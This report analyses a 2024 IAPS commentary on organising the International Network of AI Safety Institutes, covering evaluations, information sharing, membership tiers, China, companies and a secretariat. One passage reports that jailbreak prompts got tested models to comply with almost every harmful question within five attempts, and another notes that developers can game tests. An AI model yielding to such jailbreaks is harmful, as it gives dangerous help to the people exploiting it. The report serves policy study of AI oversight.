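# The 2024 IAPS commentary on the International Network of AI Safety Institutes

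## The first AI safety institutes and the plan for a network, 2023 to October 2024

*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, by Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), is a commentary on how governments should organise the network, a new group of state bodies that was about to meet for the first time in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its three writers worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They wrote while nearly all the network's rules were still undecided, so readers can compare their proposals with what governments later did.

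### How the model began

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government body with technical staff that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Some have other names, such as the European Union's AI Office and Singapore's Digital Trust Centre.

The model for AI safety institutes is British and grew out of a project with broader aims. In April 2023 the UK government put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The UK Government's announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, is mostly about national capability, economic growth and better public services, with safety as one of several aims. When Ian Hogarth became chair that June, the responsible ministry employed one AI researcher, as he recalled in the UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*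 (2024). Eleven months later his team had more than 30 technical researchers. During those months the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce ("frontier" refers to the most advanced AI of the day) and then, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, made it a permanent AI Safety Institute. The work on AI in public services stayed in the ministry. The institute has been called the UK AI Security Institute since February 2025 and is now part of the Cabinet Office.

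In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK Government gave two main reasons for testing AI models within government. Companies tested their own models without a common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also bear on national security and need secret knowledge that only governments have. The institute would not regulate, declare any system safe, or take responsibility for a company's decision to release a model.

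In *At the Direction of President Biden, Department of Commerce to Establish U.S* (2023), the U.S. Department of Commerce announced an American institute during the same summit. The department placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. Its tasks were close to NIST's usual work: standards for testing models, ways of authenticating AI-generated content, and test environments for researchers. Japan followed on 14 February 2024 with an institute inside its Information-technology Promotion Agency. In *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), METI, the economy ministry, listed the institute's provisional duties as examining standards and methods for safety testing and working with the British and American institutes. The Japan AI Safety Institute's slides on its role, *AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (2024), state that "AISI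 is not an R&D organization".

### Evaluations and access to models

The institutes' main tool is the evaluation, an empirical test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, mostly with regard to serious risks. An early example is the UK AI Security Institute's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, from May 2024. Staff tested five language models that were already in public use, identifying them only by colour names. They asked the models over 600 expert-written chemistry and biology questions and compared the answers with those of human specialists. They also set hacking puzzles that required finding a hidden string of text, gave some of the models software tasks to carry out alone, and tried "jailbreaks", prompts written to get round the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests.

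Most of the models did about as well as the specialists on the science questions. The models could solve hacking puzzles meant for school pupils but struggled with those meant for university students, and none completed a software task that would take a person many hours. Every model that the staff tried to jailbreak complied with almost every harmful question within five attempts. These scores are now out of date, but the institute's caveat remains relevant: it offered no assurance that any model was "safe" or "unsafe", since people may use a model in ways that no tester thought of.

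Pre-deployment access is a developer's permission for an outside body to test a model before its release. It matters because testers can then find dangers before the public is exposed to them. Neither the British nor the American institute could require developers to grant it. The UK relied on pledges from the leading companies, and by May 2024 it had tested at least one frontier model before release. The US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that provided for access to major new models before and after release, as NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

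### The IAPS study of the first wave

Two of the commentary's three writers had also co-written *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), published a month earlier. That paper grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" because, it argued, all three owed much to the process that led to Bletchley. It found that all three were technical bodies within government, concentrated on the safety of advanced AI and left the rest of AI policy to others, and had no regulatory powers.

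Araujo and colleagues thought that each trait had helped. A government body has some leverage when it asks for access to a model, because a company that refuses may expect legislation to follow. The narrow technical mission had attracted well-known researchers, including Paul Christiano in the US and Geoffrey Irving in the UK. The lack of regulatory powers kept the institutes small, quick and out of political fights. This is plausible, but they inferred it from only three bodies, none of which had been called a safety institute for a full year.

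The study also sorts the institutes' work into three functions, research, standards and cooperation, and treats evaluations as central to each. Research produces the tests. The UK institute, for instance, wrote Inspect, a software platform for running evaluations, and released it as open source. Standards work turns proven tests into common protocols and benchmarks, and the American institute had the most explicit ambitions to do this. Using the same tests helps cooperation by giving officials from different countries a shared language and something concrete to exchange.

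In 2024, evaluations were central to the US and Japanese institutes mainly in their plans. Araujo and colleagues found that only the UK institute had published significant work on concrete evaluations. The US institute had the most detailed plans, with some evidence that it had started on them, and Japan's intended to draw on evaluations that other institutes had developed.

Funding was just as uneven. Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with an AISI or a similar body. They took most of their figures from *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a September 2024 comparison by the think tank Centre for Future Generations.

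| Jurisdiction | Body | Funding known in autumn 2024 | Main work, done or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Safety Institute | £100 million until 2030 | Evaluations, research, international coordination |
| US | AI Safety Institute | $10 million for 2024/25 | Evaluations, standards |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Unclear | Examining evaluation methods, standards |
| EU | AI Office | €46.5 million to set up | Regulation, codes of practice, evaluations |
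| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | $37 million to set up, in 2022 | Research |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | Evaluations |
| France | AI Evaluation Center | Unclear | Research and innovation, evaluations |

The British entry probably understates the gap between British and American funding. According to the UK Government, the £100 million was the initial investment in the taskforce, and ministers promised to maintain the 2024/25 budget each year until the end of the decade if the institute could show it was still needed. The American $10 million came from Congress one year at a time and supported around a dozen staff.

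The EU entry is also odd, but because the AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act and so has the powers that the first-wave institutes lack. The Centre for Future Generations said that the office was not an AI safety institute, and noted that it still had no head for its safety unit and no chief scientist more than 100 days after its launch. This report counts it as one because it has an AI safety unit and represents the EU among the institutes.

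### Three criticisms and the replies

One of three criticisms that Araujo and colleagues recorded, made by two opposing camps, is that the institutes' focus is too narrow. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had argued that developers can game the usual tests, that the tests cover bias and fairness poorly, and that examining a model in isolation reveals little about its effects in a hospital or a bank. Industry-minded critics, above all in the US, complained that any emphasis on safety would slow innovation while China caught up. Araujo and colleagues reply that an institute should publish its order of priorities and the criteria behind it, so that everyone can see what it has postponed and why. That may satisfy people who feel left out, but it does little to resolve the doubt about the tests themselves. The British government had partly conceded that doubt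 at the outset, when it wrote that evaluations may fail to find the limits of what a system can do.

France was already moving away from the narrow focus on safety. It had renamed the next summit in the Bletchley series the AI Action Summit and put more emphasis on innovation. Araujo and colleagues wondered whether a second wave of institutes would follow with a remit covering both the benefits of AI and its safety, and thought this model could appeal more to developing countries.

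The charge of duplication is partly that existing international bodies already do some of this work. Bodies such as the ISO write technical standards, and the United Nations gives a voice to countries without a frontier AI industry. China, which has one, preferred to work through the UN. The institutes might also duplicate one another, since each was running general tests that had little to do with its own country. A tenth institute doing the same would add less than the second did.

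The study suggests several responses here that are hard to reconcile. Institutes could contribute speed and expertise to the slower international organisations and gain legitimacy in return. They could also specialise. Japan and the Netherlands, which are important to the chip supply chain, might work on the governance of computing power, while countries with many AI experts might focus on research. Small countries could share a regional institute, an idea that experts had discussed at an Oxford workshop, as reported in *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). Another option is to accept some overlap as an extra safeguard. Araujo and colleagues acknowledge a problem with specialisation. If one institute only does research and another is part of a regulator, a company that shares confidential information with the first may not want the second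 to learn of it.

One of these replies outlined a network with different levels of membership. Core members would see most of the information and accept certain limits on their reach, while outer members would see less but have more freedom in how they approached AI safety. The commentary expanded this into three tiers a month later.

The remaining criticism concerns closeness to industry. An institute that relies on a company's goodwill for access to its models may become reluctant to embarrass it, and governments with friendly voluntary arrangements may become less willing to legislate. Araujo and colleagues recommended openness and advised the institutes to stick to technical work and leave regulation to other agencies. But institutes without regulatory powers depend most on companies' goodwill. In April 2024, the press reported that some companies had not given the UK institute the access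 it wanted, which the institute denied. Araujo and colleagues acknowledged that combining technical expertise and regulatory power in one body could have advantages, but did not explore the question further.

### From the Seoul agreement to ten members

Bilateral deals came before the network. The UK and the US agreed in April 2024 to coordinate their testing, standards and research, and the UK announced a partnership with Canada the following month. On 20 May the British institute said it wanted to build a network of AI safety institutes, which would spread the work more efficiently and make it simpler for AI companies to deal with many countries.

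The next day, at the AI Seoul Summit, the leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The leaders said that they would try to make their technical methods compatible, and that steps towards this "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring harms and incidents, and exchanging evaluations or creating them jointly. On the network itself, they committed only to a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The UK Government's press release of the same day, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, was much firmer, stating that the network "will include" sharing information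 about models.

In September, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024) gave the date of the San Francisco meeting and named ten "initial members": Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Over the summer, Kenya had joined and Germany and Italy had dropped off the list. Adan and colleagues noted that Germany and Italy would take part only through the EU, while France kept its own seat. The same ten members appear in the mission statement that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) issued at its launch. Three of them, Australia, Kenya and South Korea, were missing from the IAPS list of jurisdictions with an AISI or an equivalent, so the network included countries that could not test a frontier model from the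 start.

Most of the rest was undecided. The network had no secretariat. The British and American institutes organised its meetings and passed on information, with help from departments such as the US State Department. It also had no budget and no formal procedures for admitting members or making decisions. Its members had yet to choose their priorities, which was one purpose of the San Francisco meeting, and nobody had settled what part Chinese institutions or AI companies might play. Adan and colleagues thought the network was better described as a gathering of separate bodies than as a body in its own right.

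The network also relied on the UK and US institutes, and the US institute was much less secure. The UK institute had a promise of funding to the end of the decade. As the Centre for Future Generations had warned in September, the US institute's future depended on the elections of 5 November 2024 and on how much funding the next Congress would give NIST.

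## The commentary on what work the network should do

The Seoul statement did not rank its suggestions for joint work, which also included shared technical resources and better security for research. Adan and colleagues proposed three tests for choosing among them and concluded that the network should focus on standards, information sharing and evaluations.

### Three tests for choosing work

A topic should be urgent and important, both for AI safety in the near term and for what governments can do about it. It should suit the institutes' skills, since few other government bodies are both technical and focused on safety. The institutes should also be able to achieve more on it together than separately.

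Adan and colleagues illustrate each test with a different priority and never apply all three to any one topic, but most of the reasoning for doing so appears in the rest of the commentary. Evaluations are urgent because companies' precautions depend on them, the institutes already have the skills, and common methods would save each country from starting from scratch. The institutes could develop standards faster than the traditional standards bodies, and no institute can produce international agreement alone. Information sharing also requires more than one party, and it would keep institutes informed about models that they cannot test themselves. It relies less on their technical skills, since explaining how a country set up its institute takes no special expertise.

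Few topics on the Seoul list would fail these tests. Monitoring incidents, for example, is urgent, partly technical, and of little use if ten countries do it in incompatible ways. Adan and colleagues give it a minor place, as a source of shared definitions and a possible subject for a working group, and do not explain why it comes below the others. The tests could produce a ranking, since urgency and the gains from collaboration are matters of degree, but the commentary contains no scores or weights, so the tests only show which topics qualify.

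*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published a week before the San Francisco meeting, shows what a ranking might look like. It compared nine policy areas on four factors: whether harm crosses borders, whether companies could move to countries with laxer rules, whether some governments lack the capacity to act, and whether national systems need to work together. It found strong benefits from international work on model evaluations and risk management protocols, which supports two of the commentary's choices. Incident monitoring, tracing the origin of digital content, and overseeing companies that rent out computing power also did well. Benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias.

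The three tests also don't account for the resources a task needs. Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gave resources more weight in *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, also written before the meeting. They reported that the more established institutes had only about 20 to 30 staff each. They advised members to carry out a few achievable projects well, beginning with a research agenda, and to leave a common approach to testing for the medium term. This is probably the more useful advice for a network without a budget, because it identifies what members should do first.

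### Safety frameworks and acceptable risk

Adan and colleagues wanted members of the network, which was not a standard-setting body, to agree on good practice that formal standards bodies could later adopt. They pointed to several topics that NIST considered ready for standardisation, such as terminology, measurement methods and incident response plans, but their main suggestion was safety frameworks.

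A safety framework is a company's published statement of which precautions it will take at which levels of AI capability or risk. Sixteen companies promised at Seoul to publish one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. The deadline was the Paris summit of February 2025. In November 2024, Adan and colleagues knew of only three companies that had published a framework: Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. There was little agreement on what a framework should contain, so the institutes still had a chance to influence what the other companies wrote.

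The institutes could measure how much a given safeguard reduces a given risk, work out what a complete safety process includes, and find ways to check that a company is doing what it promised. This work would make it easier to tell a serious framework from a superficial one. If governments later based rules on the frameworks, those rules would also be less likely to diverge.

Later evidence suggests that the commentary identified a real problem. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, an interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, counted at least twelve companies with frameworks and noted that the differences between them made standardisation harder. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades twelve of them, describes many of the commitments as too vague to tell whether a company has kept them. A company that adopted every leading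 practice found among its peers would score 54%, three times the median. Agreement on existing best practice would therefore help a great deal, but the institutes would also have to find out what works better. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes fuller frameworks from five leading companies, but some still lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clarity about who decides.

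It is less certain that the institutes were ready for this work. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy brief that Guest mentored, argues for their involvement but concedes that most of them, including the British one, would need a wider mandate and more staff. Standards work therefore met the test of fit more because of the institutes' potential than because of their record.

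Adan and colleagues left one question about frameworks outside the network's scope, namely how much risk from AI development is acceptable. They considered this more a question of values than of evidence. Testers can measure how often a safeguard blocks requests for help with a biological weapon, but a government cannot decide from measurements alone what failure rate to tolerate. CSIS made a similar distinction, comparing AI with cars and aircraft. Countries can measure robustness on the same scale and still require different levels of it.

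The commentary is not consistent about this. It gives risk thresholds as an example of information that institutes might share, which is unproblematic if each country only reports its own. But it also expresses the hope that joint work on evaluations will lead to shared expectations about "appropriate safety thresholds", and calling a threshold appropriate requires a view of how much risk is acceptable. The policy brief that Guest mentored openly recommends common safety thresholds for the Seoul signatories, on the ground that they have similar values. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) makes a distinction that is easier to apply: each jurisdiction may want to set its own thresholds, but institutes can look for agreement on how likely a harmful event is and what its consequences would be.

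Leaving the question out also had a drawback, because companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable while governments leave the matter open. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that there were still no clear methods for defining acceptable risk or linking capabilities to it, and that companies' thresholds were often implicit in the responses they chose.

### What the institutes could tell one another

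Adan and colleagues saw very little risk in sharing four kinds of information: lessons from setting up an institute, evaluation standards (which models to test, and for what), software for running the tests, and definitions of an AI incident. They expected institutes to be more reluctant to share anything that could help others build more powerful systems. Examples include the architecture of a model under evaluation and elicitation techniques, which testers use to bring out the full extent of a model's abilities.

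Elicitation shows how hard it is to separate safety knowledge from knowledge that improves AI. A tester needs elicitation techniques to find out what a model could do in the wrong hands, and a developer can use the same techniques to improve a product. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which made models much better at many tasks.

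Evaluation results were a harder case. Sharing some of them would prevent duplicated work and inform institutes that have no access to the models. But companies might grant less access if they knew the results would be shared, and governments might not want to share some findings, such as those about cyberattacks, with every member.

Thurnherr worked this out in more detail in a paper that was still unpublished when Adan and colleagues adapted their low-risk list from it. She asked whether each kind of information includes sensitive company property, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. If both answers are no, she recommended that the British and American institutes share it by default. If either is yes, they should keep it from the network for now, though they might give it to a trusted ally. They should decide the rest case by case.

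| Information | Adan and colleagues | Thurnherr |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional lessons, evaluation standards and software, incident definitions | Very low risk | Share by default |
| Evaluation results, once the model is public | Share some, with trade-offs | Case by case |
| Detailed evaluation methods, including elicitation | Institutes may prefer to withhold elicitation techniques | Case by case |
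| Evaluation results before the model's release | No separate category | Withhold from the network |
| Secret technical details of a model | Institutes may prefer to withhold | Withhold from the network |

The agreement in the top row isn't independent confirmation, since one list comes from the other. Thurnherr is more helpful on the middle of the table, where she shows that timing and detail matter as much as subject. A test result that is too sensitive for the network the day before a model's release can be discussed the day after. She also acknowledges that her categories are too broad and that finer ones would leave fewer cases unclear. However, her analysis starts from British and American interests. An institute in Nairobi or Singapore, with no frontier company to protect, would gain more from openness and risk less.

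The most valuable information about particular models is largely also the least shareable. An institute without access to a new model would most like to know what others found before its public release, which is what Thurnherr would withhold. Low-risk material is easier to share, but a network adds less by sharing it. The British testing software, Inspect, was already open source, so nobody needed a network to obtain it. Incident definitions are an exception because they contain no secrets but become useful only when several countries adopt the same ones. The commentary's third test therefore favours agreeing on definitions and standards over passing on documents, though the commentary does not make this distinction.

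The commentary recommended better channels for sharing information. Members could share much of it through informal contacts and bilateral agreements, but the commentary suggested that they use the San Francisco meeting to agree on mechanisms for sharing, and that a more developed network might one day have a clearing house. Its model was the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. It credited FATF with facilitating secure exchange between financial intelligence units, the national agencies that receive reports of suspicious transactions.

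The comparison is slightly off, because the secure platform is provided by the Egmont Group, an organisation of 182 member units that is separate from the FATF. The Egmont Group admits a unit only after checking it against requirements derived from FATF standards, including operational independence. In the group's *Operational Guidance for FIU Activities and the Exchange of Information* (2013), members also affirm the FATF's recommendations on such units and on international cooperation. This arrangement is a better lesson for the AI institutes than the one the commentary describes, since it combines common rules with vetted users, and the network had neither. FATF standards also require banks to report suspicious transactions, whereas the British and American institutes got much of their information from companies that could stop providing it.

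### Shared evaluations and the national-security exception

Adan and colleagues expected three gains from collaborating on evaluations. First, institutes might solve problems of method faster, especially for new capabilities that need new kinds of test. In 2024 testers could not reliably assess whether a system might act autonomously in unexpected ways, or how far test results held in the real world. Second, compatible procedures would make it easier for each country to run evaluations and for companies to deal with several evaluators. Third, shared expectations of what counts as adequate testing would help governments coordinate their oversight and companies comply with it.

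They made an exception for national security. Methods for testing whether a model can help with an attack often involve classified information, and could be dangerous if widely known. Only institutes that have secure facilities and whose countries already share intelligence might exchange them. The commentary does not name these countries, but Australia, Canada, the UK and the US belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and Australia did not yet have an institute.

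This is a large exception, because national-security testing is Adan and colleagues' own example of work that the institutes are uniquely placed to do. Most members could not join the work that best passes the test of fit. The full network is left with more general work on how to design tests, report them and judge whether their results are reliable. Bucknall and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about rival states, a harder case than a network of mostly friendly ones. They thought it was more difficult to cooperate on evaluations than on protocols such as safety frameworks, but saw less risk in research on the reliability of tests and in tests for false or biased content.

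Too much compatibility can also cause problems. Thurnherr warned of a research "monoculture", in which every institute relies on the same methods and nobody checks them independently. She added that an institute may find it harder to correct a strategy once others have adopted it. The commentary treats overlap mainly as waste, although the IAPS study had considered it as a safeguard.

### Working alongside other forums

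The network was one of many international efforts on AI. The AI summits continued, the G7 had its Hiroshima Process on advanced AI, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI were active, the ISO was writing standards, and the UN was planning a scientific panel. Adan and colleagues proposed to avoid duplication by keeping the network technical and focused on implementation. They expected scientists and technical staff in San Francisco, not heads of government. They wrote that topics outside this remit still mattered, but that other forums could take them up.

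The commentary adopted the IAPS study's idea of trading expertise for legitimacy in the network's dealings with these forums. For instance, the network might contribute to the UN panel's reports or to the international scientific report on AI safety that the British institute was leading. CSIS gave the G7's code of conduct as a practical example of where such expertise is needed. The code tells developers to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks but gives little detail on how, and diplomats who staff such initiatives often lack the technical knowledge to add it.

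The exchange makes most sense for formal standards. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI usually revises a standard only every five years, which is far too slow for frontier AI. But the committee has a trusted name and 39 participating members, including Brazil and India. The network could draft a standard quickly and submit it to the committee.

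Legitimacy might be harder to gain than the commentary implies. The same brief rates standards made only by the Seoul signatories low on legitimacy, and predicts resistance from China and from standards bodies protecting their position. Countries with no part in the drafting might see the later vote as a formality. The institutes also had few experts, and time spent explaining evaluations to the G7 or the UN left those experts less time to improve the evaluations.

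## The commentary on membership, China, companies and a secretariat

The network could also gain legitimacy by admitting more countries. The US government had called the first ten members "initial", which suggested that it expected others. Adan and colleagues saw good reasons for growth. An autonomous cyberattack or an AI-assisted biological weapon could harm any country. A larger network could more easily spread consistent standards, particularly to countries that build AI close to the frontier, such as China and the United Arab Emirates, neither of which was a member. New members could contribute money, staff and facilities, and might notice dangers that the first ten had overlooked.

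The 2024 IAPS commentary also describes drawbacks to expanding the network. Newcomers may know less about AI safety and have weaker cybersecurity, and existing members may refuse to work closely with a rival. Admitting companies would revive the worry about industry influence that the IAPS study had recorded.

Other advisers weighed the same trade-off that autumn. CSIS was more cautious. It suggested that countries should show minimum expertise and capacity before joining, and that the network could reach other countries through partnerships with bodies such as the OECD and the G20. Kenya, already a member, might have failed such a test. In *AI safety concerns transcend borders*, written for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, LaRivee (2024) wanted more outreach to Latin America and Africa because the membership leaned towards rich Western countries. The Future Society, an AI governance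 non-profit, summarised its advice in *Safer together* and saw the EU's seat as a model for regional institutes. Adan and colleagues also mentioned regional institutes, but they mainly proposed admitting more parties on unequal terms.

### Three tiers of membership

For its three tiers, the commentary pointed to precedents such as the ISO and the World Trade Organization.

| Tier | Who qualifies | Rights | Duties |
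|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established AISI or equivalent body | Vote, lead working groups, use all shared resources | Take part in all activities, help run the network |
| Associate | Countries whose government work on AI safety is still nascent | Join working groups, use some resources, follow decisions without a vote | Contribute to working groups, share relevant information |
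| Observer | Other countries, international organisations, academic institutions, companies | Join particular groups or projects, use selected resources | Give expert advice, support public engagement |

Applied strictly, these criteria would have demoted some of the founders. CSIS noted that Kenya and Australia had not said whether they would set up an institute, so under the tiers both would presumably have become associates and lost their vote. The commentary has no transitional arrangement for them. CSIS also described the network as working by consensus, or by letting members opt in, because nobody had chosen another rule. Under consensus, the two countries could have blocked the change.

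The commentary is unclear about whether countries can be observers. Its table includes "other countries" in the observer tier, but the explanation below it opens the tier to "actors other than countries" and then gives governments without active AI safety efforts as an example. Perhaps such a government could send an adviser without joining as a state. Most governments had no AI safety programme in 2024, so this ambiguity affects more countries than any other part of the scheme.

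Core members' right to all shared resources also seems to conflict with the advice to keep some national-security methods among intelligence partners. The two are compatible if "shared" means shared with the whole network, but then core membership gives no right to the most sensitive findings, which a few governments would keep exchanging among themselves.

### China as the hard case

China builds frontier AI and had shown some willingness to discuss AI safety with other countries, but existing members, above all the US, worried that it would misuse the technology. Adan and colleagues offered two ways to include China without making it a full member.

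The Chinese government could become an associate. Core members could then work with it where their interests overlapped, without having to cooperate on subjects such as human rights. The UK took a similar approach at Bletchley, inviting Chinese officials to some meetings but not others.

The associate tier is meant for governments that have only begun to work on AI safety, but Adan and colleagues stretched it to include countries with significant programmes that core members are reluctant to work with closely. Associate status would therefore mean either that a country is not ready or that core members do not trust it. A country that is not ready can earn promotion by building an institute, but the commentary offers no such path to one that core members distrust.

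A test case for the criteria arose within three months, when several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025. They presented it as China's counterpart to the AISIs. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and does not test models itself, although several of its members do. Its structure as a coalition of existing institutions could hardly disqualify it, since the Canadian and French institutes are built in much the same way. China would be eligible for the core if CnAISDA counted as "equivalent" to an AISI, but the commentary does not define that term.

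The other option was to admit particular Chinese institutions or scholars as observers, without the government. The candidates came largely from IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a review of public sources that Guest had co-written. The Shanghai AI Lab had built OpenCompass, a widely used evaluation platform, and SALAD-Bench, a safety test that includes whether models help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank inside the industry ministry, ran its own testing platform. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University studied policy and organised international meetings, and its leaders had repeatedly expressed concern about extreme risks. The commentary also named four scholars, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy expert Xue Lan.

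This would do little to keep the Chinese state at a distance. CAICT belongs to a ministry, and its tests cover "public order and morality" alongside violent content and gender bias. The Shanghai AI Lab has government backing and exists mainly to support the Chinese AI industry, so institutes that hesitate to share elicitation techniques would also hesitate to share them with the lab. The Tsinghua institute is further from both government and industry, but it does policy research and has less to offer on testing. IAPS dealt with this by matching institutions to topics, such as CAICT to evaluations and the Tsinghua institute to international cooperation.

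American politicians were divided over China's participation. In September 2024, when China's absence came up, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the hosts were still working out which other scientists might come. She added that every country should be able to agree on keeping AI out of nuclear weapons and bioterrorism, according to ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*. But in a recorded message to the San Francisco meeting, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, warned against letting the Chinese Communist Party "write the rules of the road", Time reported. LaRivee thought a narrow technical mandate could make room for Chinese experts later.

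None of the nine recommendations from CSIS mentions China. The Future Society suggested in *Safer together* that the network engage with the China-BRICS AI centre, which would mean China cooperating from outside the network. Leaving China out entirely had a drawback, because China could organise other countries itself. Its World AI Cooperation Organisation had grown to 38 members by August 2026, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026).

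### AI companies as observers

Adan and colleagues also favoured admitting AI companies as observers. Industry has much of the expertise on standard evaluation methods, the classification of dangerous capabilities and model documentation, and working groups on these subjects could use it. The risk is capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to check.

The commentary suggests keeping companies out of some groups, such as one that sets the network's priorities. In other groups, companies might attend only some meetings or give their views mainly through formal consultations. The network could also require them to keep the voluntary promises they had made at the White House and in Seoul. This requirement would be hard to apply because many commitments in the safety frameworks turned out to be vague, and the commentary does not say who would judge compliance.

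Civil society groups could act as a counterweight. The commentary says it will discuss their relationship with the network but only lists them among possible observers. *Safer together* argues more clearly that they should have a place, as a critical voice for the public. The CSIS paper, which Microsoft funded, makes no recommendation about companies' role in the network.

Adan and colleagues opposed, for now, giving the whole network pre-deployment access to models. They accepted that such access would let more institutes test models before release, save companies from dealing with each institute separately and make safety testing and incident reporting more consistent, but they thought three problems outweighed these benefits.

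One was that the information is sensitive. Details of an unreleased model are trade secrets, and they could help others build a model with the same dangerous abilities. Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely, especially if its cybersecurity is weaker than that of the British and American institutes. Adan and colleagues doubted that even the core members should all have such details.

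The parties to the existing deals also probably preferred to keep them bilateral. ABC News reported, for example, that OpenAI had given the British and American institutes early access to its o1 model. In a bilateral deal, a company knows who will see its secrets, whereas a deal with the network might also reveal them to the EU AI Office, which can enforce the law against it. The British and American institutes had the closest relationships with companies and might not want to arrange the same access for the other members.

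Finally, the network had no leverage of its own over companies. Adan and colleagues thought that companies cooperated with the British and American governments largely because they were located in those countries and could be pressured there. The EU, a member of the network, did have regulatory powers, but using them to win access for the other members would have confirmed companies' fears about a shared arrangement.

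Sensitivity is the strongest of these objections, because it would remain even if every company were willing. Mutual recognition, an idea from The Future Society described in *Safer together*, would partly avoid this objection. One institute would test a model and the others would accept the result, so companies would face fewer repeated tests and fewer people would handle the model. But the other institutes would have to trust the result without necessarily seeing the evidence, and they could reasonably do that only after agreeing on methods.

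### The secretariat and its permanent seats

Adan and colleagues wanted to turn the coordinating work of the British and American institutes into a small secretariat. Countries with the most developed institutes, probably the UK and the US, would hold permanent positions, and one to three other core members would join them for limited periods. Associates and observers could contribute ideas. The secretariat would support technical cooperation and act as a contact point for other forums, without becoming a centre of power. More positions could rotate as other countries built strong institutes.

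The commentary leaves three alternatives for later. A single institute could host the secretariat, members could take turns as in the G7, or an international organisation such as the OECD or the UN could take it on. *Safer together* compares similar options in more detail. Taking turns spreads influence but lets priorities drift and loses experience at each handover. A permanent host country provides continuity, though others may suspect it of favouring its own interests. An international organisation has credibility and established ways of sharing costs, but it would probably be slower, focus less on frontier risks and find it harder to work with companies. The commentary's mixed model gets continuity from the permanent seats and some breadth from the rotating ones, but it doesn't remove the suspicion of bias, since the same two countries would always hold the permanent seats.

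CSIS did not propose a secretariat, but it wanted members' influence to match the money, time and expertise they contributed. In 2024 this would also have favored American and British leadership, and CSIS said it hoped the US would lead. But under the CSIS rule a country that contributed less would lose influence, whereas a country with a permanent seat would keep it regardless of what it contributed.

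American support was already uncertain, and the Centre for Future Generations thought the UK might end up in charge. Donald Trump had won the election by the time of the San Francisco meeting, and O'Brien and Ortutay (2024) reported in *US gathers allies to talk AI safety* that his promise to repeal Joe Biden's main AI policy overshadowed the delegates' work. The Future Society warned in *Safer together* that political shifts could end cooperation between institutes. The commentary does not mention the election. Tying the permanent seats to continued staff and funding would have been safer.

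If influence depended strictly on contribution, and money counted heavily, Britain could outweigh several other members combined, and poorer countries would have little reason to join. CSIS put the UK institute's budget at about £50 million a year, against roughly $10 million for a typical member.

### Working groups and money

Working groups made up of some of the members would do much of the joint work. Adan and colleagues feared that without these groups, a growing network would settle for whatever every member could accept. Standing groups would handle lasting priorities, such as monitoring harms and incidents. Project groups would run for a fixed term and produce something specific, such as a new evaluation or a guide to reducing a particular risk.

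Project groups are the most practical part of the design. Members could try working with a Chinese laboratory or an AI company on one low-risk subject without first deciding what status China should have, and if it went badly, the arrangement would end with the project.

The standing groups need tighter limits on their topics. The commentary suggests taking topics from the US institute's consortium of more than 200 organisations, but the nine areas CSIS lists for that consortium include workforce skills and how people make sense of AI in different settings. Neither has much to do with the narrow technical remit that Adan and colleagues wanted for the network.

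CSIS thought that mature institutes such as those of the US, the UK and Singapore should do more of the work for now, with Kenya or Australia contributing in more specialised ways. *Safer together* also favours specialisation, but warns that an institute should not depend on a partner for something critical.

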